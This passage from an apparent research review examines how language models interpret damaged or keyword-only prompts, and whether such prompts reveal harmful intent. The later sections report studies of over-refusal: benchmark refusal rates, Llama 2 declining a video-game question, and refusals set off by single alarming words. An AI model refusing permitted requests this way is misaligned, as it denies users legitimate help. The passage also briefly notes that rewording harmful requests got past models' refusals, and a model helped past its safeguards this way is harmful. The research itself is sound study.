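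Damage to the answer options could also have lowered the multiple-choice scores. Adeyemi and colleagues found that LLMLingua-2 deletes the letters that label the options, which brought ARC-Easy accuracy down to 6 or 7 per cent. They state that their own filter keeps these letters, but it may still lose the label "A", because it deletes articles and the tagging software could mistake the label for one. The filter can also delete the options themselves. Its keyword-only rule removes adjectives, so a question with the choices "hot", "cold", "wet" and "dry" would lose all four. GPT-5.4's score on ARC-Easy fell from 90.5 per cent to 24.5 per cent on keyword-only prompts and 12.7 per cent on nouns and numbers. Guessing among four options would give 25 per cent.

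The reply limit also shrinks from level to level, so the levels differ in more than the words removed. On CommonsenseQA, Claude Haiku 4.5's replies to intact questions averaged 170 tokens. At the nouns-and-numbers level, the limit was 150 tokens and replies averaged 147, so the software must have cut most of them short. A model that explains before answering would often have lost its answer. In the bottom row, models had 20 tokens to solve a mathematics problem, so those scores are almost useless for judging comprehension.

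Finally, Adeyemi and colleagues did not count how often models asked what the user meant. Asking is a sensible response to a list of nouns, but it would have scored zero.

The GPT models' telegraphic scores on GSM8K are therefore the most informative, and the scores at deeper levels probably understate how much meaning the models recovered. However, GSM8K has been public since 2021, so a model may have recognised some problems from a few words, which would inflate its scores.

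Adeyemi and colleagues also did not test the strongest current models. They included no Gemini model, no Claude model newer than Sonnet 4.6 and no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.4. The identifier they list for GPT-5.4 belongs to a GPT-5 version from August 2025, so the model they tested may be older than GPT-5.4.

### Missing information and poor reading

A model can fail on a keyword-only prompt because the remaining words don't contain enough information to identify the request, or because the model fails to infer the request from them. A better model can fix only the second problem.

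Suppose a problem reads, "Tom has 5 more apples than Ann, who has 7. How many apples does Tom have?" The keyword-only filter leaves "Tom has 5 apples Ann has 7 apples does Tom have". This changes the answer from 12 to 5, and no reader would suspect a deletion because the remaining words make sense. In the original version of the problem about Janet's ducks, LLMLingua-2 similarly deleted the four eggs that go into the muffins when Adeyemi and colleagues set it to keep half of the tokens. A careful reader would then subtract only the three eggs eaten at breakfast and answer $26. At this setting, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B each solved only 20 to 35 per cent of the GSM8K problems.

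The keyword-only version in the table is different because it still contains everything needed to calculate the answer, $18. A model that fails on it has either misinterpreted it or had its reply cut short.

Comparing two models on the same prompts gives a rough idea of how often failures come from missing information and how often from poor reading. GPT-5.4 solved 41.5 per cent of the keyword-only GSM8K problems, so at least that share still contained the necessary information, leaving aside lucky guesses and memorised problems. GPT-4o solved 22.1 per cent, so it failed on at least 19 per cent of the problems even though they were solvable. The scores don't show which cause explains the 58.5 per cent that GPT-5.4 got wrong. Giving the same prompts to people, or to a much stronger model, would narrow this down.

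The effect also depends on which words the filter keeps. *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* reports much milder effects from its "caveman" mode, which keeps more kinds of word. The mode removed 35 per cent of the tokens from 1,242 prompts, but GPT-4o-mini's replies still scored 0.910 for similarity to its replies to the full prompts, compared with 0.978 when the prompts were virtually unchanged. Similarity is a lenient measure, though, since two solutions to the duck problem can match almost word for word and end in different totals. Even on this kind of measure, scores for one task fell sharply when a related setting removed the function words. That task, choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, depends on small words that specify exactly what is happening.

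Deleting individual words may be the wrong way to compress a text heavily. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down*, used an automated search to find the best grammatical rules for shortening a text. They scored each set of rules by how well models answered questions, both from the shortened text and from a version another model had rebuilt from it, and used the lower score. The best rules dropped individual words when compression was light, but shifted to dropping whole sentences as compression increased.

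### Gist and detail

Models recover the gist of a request from damaged text much more reliably than they recover its details. The gist is the request's general subject and aim, while the details are the quantities, conditions, negations and relations that distinguish it from similar requests.

Li's experiments already showed this difference. ChatGPT wrote summaries and answered specific questions from shortened texts, and Li scored each output by how many words it shared with a reference based on the full text. Deleting half of the phrases lowered the summary score from 0.57 to 0.50 and the answer score from 0.69 to 0.49.

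Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Telegraph English*, tested main claims and fine details separately, using two sets of multiple-choice questions about long documents. The questions about details had wrong options such as 4.3 per cent where the document had 4.8. When LLMLingua-2 kept half of the tokens, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 4.5 points on the main claims (from 99.1 to 94.6 per cent) and by 11.8 points on the details (from 93.8 to 82.0 per cent). When it kept only a third, accuracy on the details fell by about 21 points. These models only had to recognise the right detail among four options, which is easier than supplying it unaided.

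Arbuzov and colleagues report that the loss on details was three to four times the loss on main claims. For GPT-4o-mini, the only model tested on both, the ratio was closer to 2.6. Their own method, which rewrites text in a terse notation instead of deleting words, lost less overall but still lost more on details than on main claims. It shortened a legal deadline of 30 calendar days to "30D", which could mean calendar or business days. *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs* (2025) found that a method that encodes text as vectors also preserved the topic but lost key details.

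A model can sometimes recognise a harmful request from the gist alone, because any request with that aim would be objectionable. In many other cases it also needs a few details, such as who owns something, who has agreed to it, or whether the user wants to cause an outcome or prevent it. Exact quantities matter less often. A model that gets Janet's income wrong in a GSM8K problem may still understand that the user is asking about selling eggs, so a low GSM8K score does not show that the model would miss a harmful aim.

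Small words often carry details that affect whether a request is harmful. The keyword-only filter reduces both "How do I read my messages from another phone?" and "How do I read her messages from another phone?" to "do read messages phone", although the second may be a request to spy on someone. The telegraphic filter keeps "my" and "her" but deletes prepositions, including "with" and "without". It therefore turns both "Can I publish her photos with her consent?" and "Can I publish her photos without her consent?" into "I publish her photos her consent?"

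## How do models infer a request from fragments, and where does the ability come from?

A reader who receives "I publish her photos her consent?" has to decide whether "with" or "without" is missing before "her consent". Both fit the remaining words, so the reader relies on what people usually ask and which words they usually leave out. Probability theory shows how to combine these two considerations. That calculation is a useful description of what language models do with damaged prompts, although nobody programmed them to perform it.

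### Weighing the possible requests

The rule is:

P(request | words) ∝ P(request) × P(words | request)

The first factor on the right, the prior, is how common the request is. The second, the likelihood, is the chance that a person with this request would send exactly these words. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, the reader multiplies the two factors for each possible request and divides each product by the sum of all the products.

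Suppose a model receives "Remove wine cotton shirt bleach", and only three requests are possible. The first two columns of figures are invented, and the rest follow from them and the rules of the keyword-only filter.

| Request | How common | Chance that a hurried user types these words | Product | Probability if a hurried user typed them | Probability if the filter produced them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
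| Remove wine from a cotton shirt with bleach | 50% | 20% | 0.100 | 92% | 56% |
| Remove wine from a cotton shirt without bleach | 40% | 2% | 0.008 | 7% | 44% |
| Remove wine and bleach from a cotton shirt | 10% | 1% | 0.001 | 1% | 0% |

A hurried user may well drop "with" but will seldom drop "without", because the request depends on it. The filter deletes both, so the first two requests always leave the same five words, and only their prior probabilities distinguish them. The filter keeps the original order, which rules out the third request, because that would have become "Remove wine bleach cotton shirt". Shuffling the five words would remove the information in their order and return the probabilities to 50, 40 and 10 per cent.

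The same words therefore justify a confident reading in one case but little more than a guess in the other. Models learn from text that people wrote, so they have presumably learned how people shorten sentences, but not how a part-of-speech filter does. This may be one reason why GPT-4's reconstructions of the compressed meeting transcripts were fluent but contained factual errors.

Context changes the prior probability of each possible request. If the user has just complained that bleach ruined another shirt, a request for a method without bleach becomes much more probable. Harmful requests are weighed in the same way, but their prior is lower because they are rare.

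### How people read faulty sentences

Psychologists use the same rule, which they call the noisy-channel model, to explain how people understand sentences that contain mistakes. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) also expresses the rule in terms of surprisal, the self-information that Selective Context uses to score tokens. The best reading is the one with the lowest total surprisal. For the hurried user, the request with bleach has a surprisal of 1 bit from the prior and 2.3 bits from the likelihood, for a total of 3.3 bits, compared with 7.0 for the request without bleach.

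"The cook handed the soup the guest" literally means that the soup received the guest. Most readers assume that the guest got the soup, because a writer can easily leave out "to". "The cook handed the guest to the soup" is just as absurd, but correcting it means assuming that the writer added a stray "to", which is a less common slip. Gibson and colleagues found in 2013 that people correct the second kind of sentence less often. ChatGPT showed the same pattern in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023). It gave a non-literal reading to 74 per cent of the implausible sentences overall, and to 92 per cent of those that a missing "to" would explain. Its readings therefore depended on the kind of error as well as on how implausible the sentence was. Vicuna, a smaller open model, did not make this distinction.

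Researchers have also used language models to estimate human readers' prior expectations about what a sentence was meant to say. Sentences such as "More people have been to Paris than I have" sound acceptable until readers try to say what they mean. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) combined a language model's probabilities for the sentences people might have intended with the number of edits between each one and the actual sentence. This combined measure helped predict how strongly such sentences mislead people.

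A reader who relies too heavily on prior expectations will ignore a sentence's literal meaning. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026), models judged whether an implausible sentence expressed its implausible meaning. The correct answer was "yes", but models answered "no" more often when they had to do arithmetic at the same time. A model that reads a request this way will answer a more common question than the one the user asked.

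### Why predicting text involves guessing intentions

A base model learns only to predict text, so it is not obvious why it should work out what anyone wants. Jiang (2023), in *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, argues that good prediction requires it. In this theory, a writer first chooses an intention and then a message that expresses it. The intention is latent, meaning that the reader sees only the message. The probability of a reply is then an average over the possible intentions:

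P(reply | prompt) = sum over intentions of P(intention | prompt) × P(reply | prompt, intention)

A model that predicts replies perfectly must therefore behave as if it had inferred the user's intention, even though its training data never state one. If one intention is almost certain, it determines nearly the whole sum. Jiang calls the remaining doubt ε and proves that the model's probability for any reply is within ε of what it would be if the intention were known. If the user did want to use bleach, ε is about 0.08 for the hurried user's prompt and 0.44 for the filter's prompt.

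Jiang also states that when two independent messages express the same intention, their doubts can be multiplied together, so two messages with a doubt of 0.2 each leave a doubt of 0.04. This is too optimistic as a general rule because it counts the prior twice. With two equally common intentions, the remaining doubt is (0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), or about 0.06. If both messages lack the word that would decide between the intentions, the second doesn't reduce the doubt at all, so a user who repeats a keyword-only request with different keywords may be no easier to understand.

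The proofs assume a model that matches the true distribution of language exactly, and Jiang accepts that they don't apply to small models. In a simulation with artificial languages and six possible intentions, a model with 21 million parameters performed close to the ideal when messages were clear, and slightly less so as they became more ambiguous. Prompts that a filter has reduced to nouns are probably rare in training data, so a real model may be much worse at inferring intentions from them than an ideal model would be.

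### Text that only models can read

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested models on text that people can hardly read. They built strings in which many of a passage's words appear out of order among symbols, bits of code and foreign words. Models can often translate these strings back into the original passage. The researchers then asked the models plain-English questions about the passages.

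One set of questions covered 100 invented facts, mostly about companies that don't exist, so the models could not answer from memory. The other set was 100 easy GSM8K problems, which require calculation. For comparison, Duan and colleagues also shuffled the words of each passage and inserted symbols. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five models that weren't used to construct the strings.

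| Model | Facts, intact | Facts, shuffled with symbols | Facts, constructed string | Arithmetic, intact | Arithmetic, shuffled with symbols | Arithmetic, constructed string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99 | 29 | 63 | 58 | 18 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 35 | 65 | 97 | 21 | 41 |
| Llama-3-70B | 97 | 73 | 93 | 100 | 38 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 98 | 73 | 93 | 91 | 32 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 61 | 88 | 95 | 25 | 53 |
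| Average | 98 | 54 | 80 | 88 | 27 | 54 |

Duan and colleagues conclude that the strings carry meaning for language models in general, rather than exploiting a fault in one model, because they worked on models with different designs and training data. The arithmetic results are the better evidence because an arithmetic problem requires the model to connect each number with the right thing, whereas a question about which company launched a product needs little more than the one company name in the passage.

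However, Duan and colleagues chose the strings because models could recover them, so the scores overstate how well models would handle randomly damaged text. The shuffled passages are closer to random damage, and with those the models solved only 27 per cent of the arithmetic problems.

Duan and colleagues deleted one token at a time from a string and measured how much Llama-3-8B's internal state changed at the end of the text, to find out which parts of the string the model used. Deleting a token from the original passage usually changed the state more than deleting an added one, so the model was evidently filtering out much of the noise.

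Duan and colleagues also looked for signs that the model was connecting the words it kept. In one example, the useful words appeared in the order "a monthly $500 salary Ruiz receives". When they converted the model's intermediate states into words, the output included "receives a salary", a phrase that was not in the input. This is suggestive, but it is only one example. In another test, the model's internal states for the jumbled and intact passages became more alike as it read the question, especially at words related to the passage. Duan and colleagues infer that the question helps the model organize the key words, although some of this convergence would happen anyway because the same question followed both versions. If they are right, a damaged request is harder for a model to interpret than a damaged passage, because it usually comes without an intact question.

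Four models solved 41 to 75 per cent of the arithmetic problems from the constructed strings. They solved only 12 to 25 per cent when Duan and colleagues instead deleted the 30 per cent of tokens that least influenced the output and kept the rest in their original order. Missing information explains at least part of the gap. For example, deletion removed the number 14 from a problem about seven starfish with five arms each and one with 14, but the constructed string kept it.

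### Prompts are not just bags of key words

A model's response can depend on the order of the words in a prompt, not only on which words it contains. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied machine-generated prompts of ten tokens that look like nonsense but make a model continue with one particular piece of text. They shuffled the tokens and compared the new continuation with the old one using BLEU, a measure of shared words and phrases on which identical texts score 1. The average score for their main model, Pythia-6.9B, was 0.03. Keeping the last token in place raised it only to 0.06.

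Ordinary sentences behaved similarly. Rakotonirina and colleagues could remove an average of 61 per cent of the tokens from passages of Wikipedia text without changing the continuation. They removed one token at a time and checked after each step that the continuation was unchanged, so the result doesn't show that random deletion is harmless. When they shuffled the remaining tokens, the score fell to 0.02.

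Producing the same continuation is a much stricter test than answering a question correctly, since even a good paraphrase can score close to zero. A continuation also depends heavily on the last few words of the text, and shuffling tokens breaks up longer words. The low scores therefore don't contradict the successes on shuffled text in other experiments. They do show that a prompt can still work after losing most of its words and yet depend on the order of those that remain.

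### How models read scrambled words

The probability rule also helps reconcile two studies of scrambled letters that seem to disagree. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, found that a word's form matters far more than its context, which they could remove with little effect. According to Sperduti, however, context lets a model tell confusable words apart.

In the Llama models they tested, Wang and colleagues examined attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. A few heads consistently connected the last piece of a scrambled word with its other pieces, and more heads did so as the scrambling got worse. Part of this increase may be an artefact, because the measure adds up attention over all the pieces of a word, and a badly scrambled word probably has more pieces. Wang and colleagues also did not switch these heads off to test whether the model needed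 them.

That study used only long words. For "relatinioshp", only one English word has a high likelihood, so context isn't needed to identify it. Short words such as "form" and "from" can have equal likelihoods, and the choice between them then depends on the prior supplied by the context.

Sperduti counted how many words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, become indistinguishable from another word when the order of their letters is lost. Of about 1.09 million distinct words, only 1,372, or roughly 0.12 per cent, do so when the inner letters lose their order. The number rises to 13,904, or 1.27 per cent, when all the letters do.

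These percentages understate the problem, because the confusable words include some of the most common in English, such as "from", "there" and "with". Sperduti therefore hid such words in their original sentences and had BERT choose between the candidates. BERT chose correctly in 96.6 per cent of 2.55 million cases with the first and last letters fixed, and in 97.0 per cent of 36.2 million cases with no letters fixed. It did badly on a few pairs that fit similar sentences. When the hidden word was "spectre" and the alternative was "sceptre", it was right only 39 per cent of the time. The rest of each sentence was intact, so the test measures how much a clean context helps. In a fully scrambled prompt, the model must also work out the context.

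### Does instruction tuning create the ability?

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) left the text intact but split it into tokens in ways the models had not seen in training. Across 20 benchmarks, the instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93 per cent of its normal performance with random splits, and 91 per cent when it received the text one character at a time. Llama-3.1-8B kept 88 and 79 per cent, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73 and 62. This helps to explain why scrambled letters, which also produce unfamiliar tokens, affect strong models so little. This tolerance may not hold outside English, since *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that it varies greatly between languages, models and tasks.

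Zheng and colleagues conclude that the tolerance arises during instruction tuning. When base models received a question one character at a time, fewer than a third of the words in their replies were common English words. But the garbled replies were sometimes relevant. One user mentioned liking to host guests and asked for a recipe for canjeero. The base model clearly recovered part of the meaning, because it replied, in badly misspelled words, that it was glad to hear the user enjoyed having guests at home.

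Zheng and colleagues propose that models treat the unusual splits as spelling mistakes. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it imitates the mistakes. Instruction tuning presents the user's message and the reply as separate turns, and the model learns to reply fluently however the user writes.

Duan and colleagues avoided this problem by placing eight solved problems in normal English before each test problem, which showed the base models what an answer should look like. Mistral-7B then solved 38 per cent of the arithmetic problems from the constructed strings, and Llama-3-8B solved 42 per cent, about half of what each scored with intact text. The tuned versions of these models scored 42 and 50 per cent without any examples. The solved problems contained no damaged text, so they can't have taught the base models to read it. Chen and colleagues' comparison of OLMo with its base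 model supports the same conclusion for mathematics and science.

The ability can even arise in a model that has never seen damaged text. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained two very small models from scratch on clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They then replaced some of the numbers with wrong or blank values and had the models predict the next one. The larger model, with about 4 million parameters, was right half the time when 40 per cent of the numbers were damaged. However, number sequences are unusually redundant, because a few intact neighbours reveal the rule. A typical request has no such rule that would let a model reconstruct a missing "not".

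To see how the model did this, Garg and Beck ran it on a damaged sequence and replaced its internal state at selected positions with the state from a clean run. In the first layer, the replacement had about 20 times as much effect at damaged positions as at intact ones. A few layers later, it had more effect at intact positions, and by the end almost all of the effect was at the position where the model makes its prediction. The information needed for the answer had therefore moved away from the damaged numbers early on. Five pretrained language models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters showed a similar shift on ordinary questions. Deleting words or replacing them with function words harmed these models the most, scrambling spelling harmed them less, and adding irrelevant sentences harmed them the least.

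The model's internal state also partly predicts whether it will fail. Garg and Beck trained a simple classifier on the first layer's response to a damaged prompt. When they compared a prompt the model would get wrong with one it would get right, the classifier assigned the higher risk to the one it would get wrong about 78 per cent of the time. A developer could use this signal to decide when the model should ask the user what they meant.

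These results suggest that instruction tuning mostly directs an ability that the base model already has. Further training can strengthen it. After training on moderately damaged sequences, Garg and Beck's larger model tolerated 90 per cent damage, up from 40. Four models that Duan and colleagues trained on constructed versions of GSM8K problems averaged 32 per cent on new constructed problems, compared with 21 per cent after training on the ordinary versions.

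In terms of Jiang's theory, the base model infers the intention behind a prompt, and tuning changes which kinds of reply follow from that intention. If this description is right, training a model to refuse a plainly worded request should also affect its replies to damaged prompts from which it infers the same intention.

### Do replies follow the intention or the wording?

Checking whether a reply is correct does not show whether the model responded to the user's purpose or to a familiar phrase. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans examine why a model's replies vary. Their strict definition of understanding requires identical distributions of replies, so writing "three" one time and "3" the next would count against a model. They therefore also give a relaxed definition, in which an evaluator assigns each reply a value, such as the number it contains, and only the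 distributions of these values must match.

They then divide the variation in the values into three shares that add up to 1:

- The intent share comes from differences between the average answers to different requests.
- The wording share comes from differences between the average answers to paraphrases of one request.
- The residual share is the variation that remains when the model answers exactly the same prompt several times.

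A model that understands its users should have a high intent share and a wording share near zero. An index combines the two requirements:

purity = intent share ÷ (intent share + wording share)

index = 2 × purity × intent share ÷ (purity + intent share)

When asked about daily waiting times, Llama-3.3-70B gave clearly different estimates for a bus stop, a medical practice and other places. Its intent share was 0.76 and its wording share was 0.14, so its purity was 0.76 ÷ 0.90, or 0.84. Its index was 0.80. When asked how many bicycles cross a bridge per hour, Llama-3.2-3B gave estimates that hardly depended on the time of day or week in the question. Its residual share was 0.93, and its index was only 0.06.

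The full experiment used 24 such estimation questions, each with 12 different intents. Kunievsky and Evans created ten paraphrases of each question by translating it through several languages and back into English, and collected 25 replies to each prompt. Intent accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in the two smallest Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and about 50 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter Llama and two Gemma models. Size alone did not explain the difference, because the 12-billion-parameter Gemma did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

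The larger models were also more sensitive to wording. In an extreme case, a model had to estimate how many hours a month a city's social planning department spends coordinating events. Some phrasings produced answers of around 40 hours, while others produced many above 100, and wording accounted for 69 per cent of the variation.

The questions have no single correct answer, and the models chose their words with some randomness, so a large residual share is unsurprising. It fell when Kunievsky and Evans reduced the randomness. An intent share of 50 per cent therefore does not mean that a model understood half of the requests. The measure also ignores accuracy, so a model that is consistently wrong can score well.

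The paraphrases were complete sentences. Two people checked a sample, and one judged that 95 per cent kept the original intent, the other 91 per cent. The results therefore don't measure recovery from damaged prompts, but the method could if researchers replaced the paraphrases with damaged versions of each request. A higher wording share would then indicate that the damage had changed how the model interpreted the request. Researchers would first have to exclude prompts that no longer contain the request.

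## Can key words show whether a request is malicious?

Identifying the most likely request isn't enough to decide whether a model should help with it. People ask about the same topic for opposite reasons, and a keyword-only prompt may not show the reason. For example, "Explain how not to plagiarise an essay" and "Explain how to plagiarise an essay" both become "Explain plagiarise essay" when reduced to key words.

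### Same words, different purposes

Harsher filters remove more of the evidence of intent. "How can I detect fraud in expense claims?" and "How can I commit fraud in expense claims?" differ by one verb, so a filter that keeps only nouns leaves "fraud expense claims" for both. A novelist who asks how a burglar would enter a house may add "for a scene in my novel" at the end of a long request, where a filter that keeps only the first fifteen tokens would remove it.

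Some innocent requests look alarming even though their key words are enough to show they're harmless. Programmers call a running program a process, and the processes it starts are its children. "How do I kill a process and all its children?" becomes "do kill process children", and a capable model can tell from "process" that the question is about computers. An input filter that reacts to "kill" near "children" would flag both versions, so the missing words don't cause the false alarm.

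In computer security, even a complete question may not reveal the asker's purpose. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, give the example "how does this persistence mechanism work?", which asks how malicious software stays on a computer after a restart. Someone removing the software and someone writing it could use the same words. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) has a class for requests whose intent could be benign or malicious. One example is a request for code that would recover the user's own account but could also break into someone else's.

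### Tests of over-refusal

A model that relies on alarming words will decline innocent requests that contain them, an error known as over-refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures this error with 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as "What's the best way to gut a fish?" It also includes 200 unsafe counterparts, written with as few changes as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process becomes one about killing a person.

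Llama 2, with Meta's original system prompt, fully refused 38 per cent of the safe questions and partly refused another 22 per cent. GPT-4 fully refused 6 per cent. A small Mistral model with no safety instructions refused almost none, but it answered even the most unsafe questions.

Llama 2 did worst on questions with a safe setting, fully refusing 24 out of 25. When asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it declined to give such advice "whether in a video game or in real life". The model had evidently recovered both the request and its setting, but refused anyway. Röttger and colleagues blame "lexical overfitting", in which models become too sensitive to particular words and phrases.

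Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of such prompts in *OR-Bench*. One model rewrote harmful requests as safe ones that other models might still refuse, and three models voted on whether each result was safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, from which Cui and colleagues picked a hard set of 1,319 that several leading models had refused. Llama-2-70B refused 96 per cent of the hard set and Llama-3.1-70B only 3 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 88 per cent, although it was one of the three voting models. The other two may have outvoted it on some of the prompts.

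Among 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts generally also refused more safe ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean the models ranked in the same order for both kinds of prompt.

Newer models do much better on the older tests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models in August 2026. Jordan counted a reply as a refusal only if two other models agreed that it was one. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused in four of the sets. *FalseReject* (2025) consists of innocent requests with suitable replies, so developers can also use it for training. StrongREJECT consists of harmful requests.

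| Model | XSTest (safe) | OR-Bench hard set (safe) | FalseReject (safe) | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 80.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, including prompts blocked by its input filter | 1.6 | 23.6 | 28.7 | 97.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 97.4 |
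| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 94.9 |

XSTest is now too easy to distinguish between these models, but every model still refuses at least 15 per cent of the innocent requests in FalseReject. The link between caution and over-refusal also looks weaker than it did in 2024. Gemini 3 Flash refused a third as many FalseReject prompts as Claude Haiku 4.5, but its refusal rate on harmful prompts was only three percentage points lower.

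The second row shows why it matters whether the input filter or the model refused. On the OR-Bench hard set, the filter blocked 17.4 per cent of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model declined another 6.2 per cent. Retraining the model would not change what the filter blocks. Jordan also found that searching for refusal phrases gives misleading totals. Across all the prompts, the search counted 32.8 per cent of GPT-5 mini's responses as refusals, while the judges counted 20.9 per cent, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, the search counted too few refusals, 7.0 per cent against the judges' 11.5.

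Refusal rates can be far higher on specialist topics. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign biology research prompts 91.7 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 41.7 per cent of the time. Each figure comes from only 12 prompts, sent five times each, so it is weak evidence of how often the model refuses biology questions in general.

### Do the words themselves cause refusals?

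Refusals appear to depend partly on particular words, not only on a prompt's topic. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested this on eight open models in *Which Words a Model Fears*. They took innocent prompts that a model had refused and replaced one influential word with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word with little influence changed them by at most 2 points. Other models, not people, checked that the synonyms preserved the meaning, so some replacements may have made a request slightly milder.

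Adding a word had an even larger effect. Zhang and colleagues took 20 innocent prompts that the small model Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused, and added one of ten highly alarming words to the end of each. The refusal rate rose by 37 percentage points more than it did with neutral words. In nearly all of these refusals, the model treated the stray word as part of the request. A stray alarming word in a damaged prompt can therefore make a model refuse an innocent user.

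Campbell and colleagues looked for the same effect in 2,390 real requests from students defending computer networks in a sanctioned competition. They sent the requests to three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. The models refused 30.5 per cent of the requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 per cent of the others. The researchers counted vague answers that avoided practical detail as refusals.

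The two groups contained different requests from different moments in the competition, although Campbell and colleagues call them semantically equivalent. A student who writes "payload" may well be asking for something more sensitive. Such words, together with any claim of authorisation, also predicted refusal poorly. Predictions based on them scored 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a classifier that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt scored 0.83. The models seem to have responded to a prompt's overall resemblance to harmful ones, and single words are only part of that resemblance.

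The models refused 21.8 per cent of requests in which students stated a legitimate purpose, such as being on the defending team, compared with 11.6 per cent of the rest. Campbell and colleagues reworded the refused requests to remove these statements, after which the first rate fell to 13.7 per cent. Part of that drop may be chance, because a model sometimes changes its answer when asked again. They also report that the models refused 50 per cent of requests with both a security term and a claim of authorisation, but their other percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests.

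### Harmful requests that are too easy to spot

A model that reacts to alarming words will do well on a test of harmful requests if the requests are full of such words. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the most widely used tests, are full of them. Real attackers rarely state a criminal aim so openly. When the requests were reworded to keep the same harmful aims without openly alarming words, models that had refused nearly all of the originals answered most of the new versions.

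Many of AdvBench's requests are also similar to each other. Golchin and Wetter counted a request as unique if its similarity to every other request in the set was no higher than a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11 per cent of AdvBench's 520 requests were unique, compared with nearly 94 per cent of an equally large sample of GSM8K's school mathematics problems. A model that has learned to refuse one AdvBench request may therefore score well on dozens of similar ones.

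*False Sense of Security* (2025) shows that a classifier can often tell harmful prompts from harmless ones without understanding them. Its classifier, which only counts words and pairs of neighbouring words, sorted more than 95 per cent of the prompts correctly on most combinations of harmful and harmless datasets. Keyword-only versions of the harmful prompts would keep most of the words that distinguish them, so a model could refuse them without recovering the request.

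Developers can make the shortcut useless by training filters on matched pairs of harmful and innocent requests. For each kind of harmful request, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) adds an innocent one on the same topic that keeps as many of the alarming words as possible, so the filter has to learn the difference in purpose. This should help with complete prompts, but it can't help if reducing them to keywords removes the words that distinguish the two requests. Closely matched pairs are the most likely to become identical in this way.

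Another filter, described in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), weighs a safe reading of each prompt against an unsafe one. It wrongly flagged 12 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts (4.8 per cent), which is a good result on questions designed to look dangerous. But ordinary requests far outnumber malicious ones, so even with a lower error rate, most of the requests a filter flags can be harmless.

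### Most flagged requests may be innocent

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 1 request in 1,000 is malicious, and that a filter catches 95 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are malicious and the filter flags 95 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 innocent ones. The share of flagged requests that are malicious is

95 ÷ (95 + 1,998) = 4.5 per cent

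so the filter stops about 21 innocent requests for every malicious one. Catching every malicious request would raise the share only to 4.8 per cent. Cutting the false alarms from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 49 per cent. A developer who wants flags to mean something should therefore work on the false alarms first.

This problem can go unnoticed on a benchmark. If half of the benchmark's prompts are malicious, 98 per cent of the prompts that the same filter flags will be malicious. But the filter flags only about 2 per cent of the 100,000 ordinary requests, so the developer could have a slower, more capable model check the flagged requests again before refusing anyone.

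The same arithmetic applies to tests of over-refusal. Cui and colleagues estimate that if a tenth of their generated prompts had been harmful, about 1.8 per cent of those that passed the vote would still be harmful. They believe the true share before the vote was lower, but 1.8 per cent of 80,000 is roughly 1,450 prompts, more than the whole hard set contains. Because the hard set consists of prompts that several models refused, harmful ones are probably overrepresented in it, and some of the refusals counted as errors may be correct.

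### How often people type only key words

A filter could treat the keyword-only form as suspicious if ordinary users rarely write that way. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Image Geolocation*, Wazzan, MacNeil and Souvenir (2024) asked 60 people to locate street scenes using either the Bing search engine or the chatbot Bing Chat. Questions made up 73 per cent of the queries to the chatbot and 17 per cent of those to the search engine. Chatbot queries were also longer, averaging 6.1 words against 4.2, and contained more determiners, prepositions and auxiliary verbs, which are mostly the words that a telegraphic filter removes.

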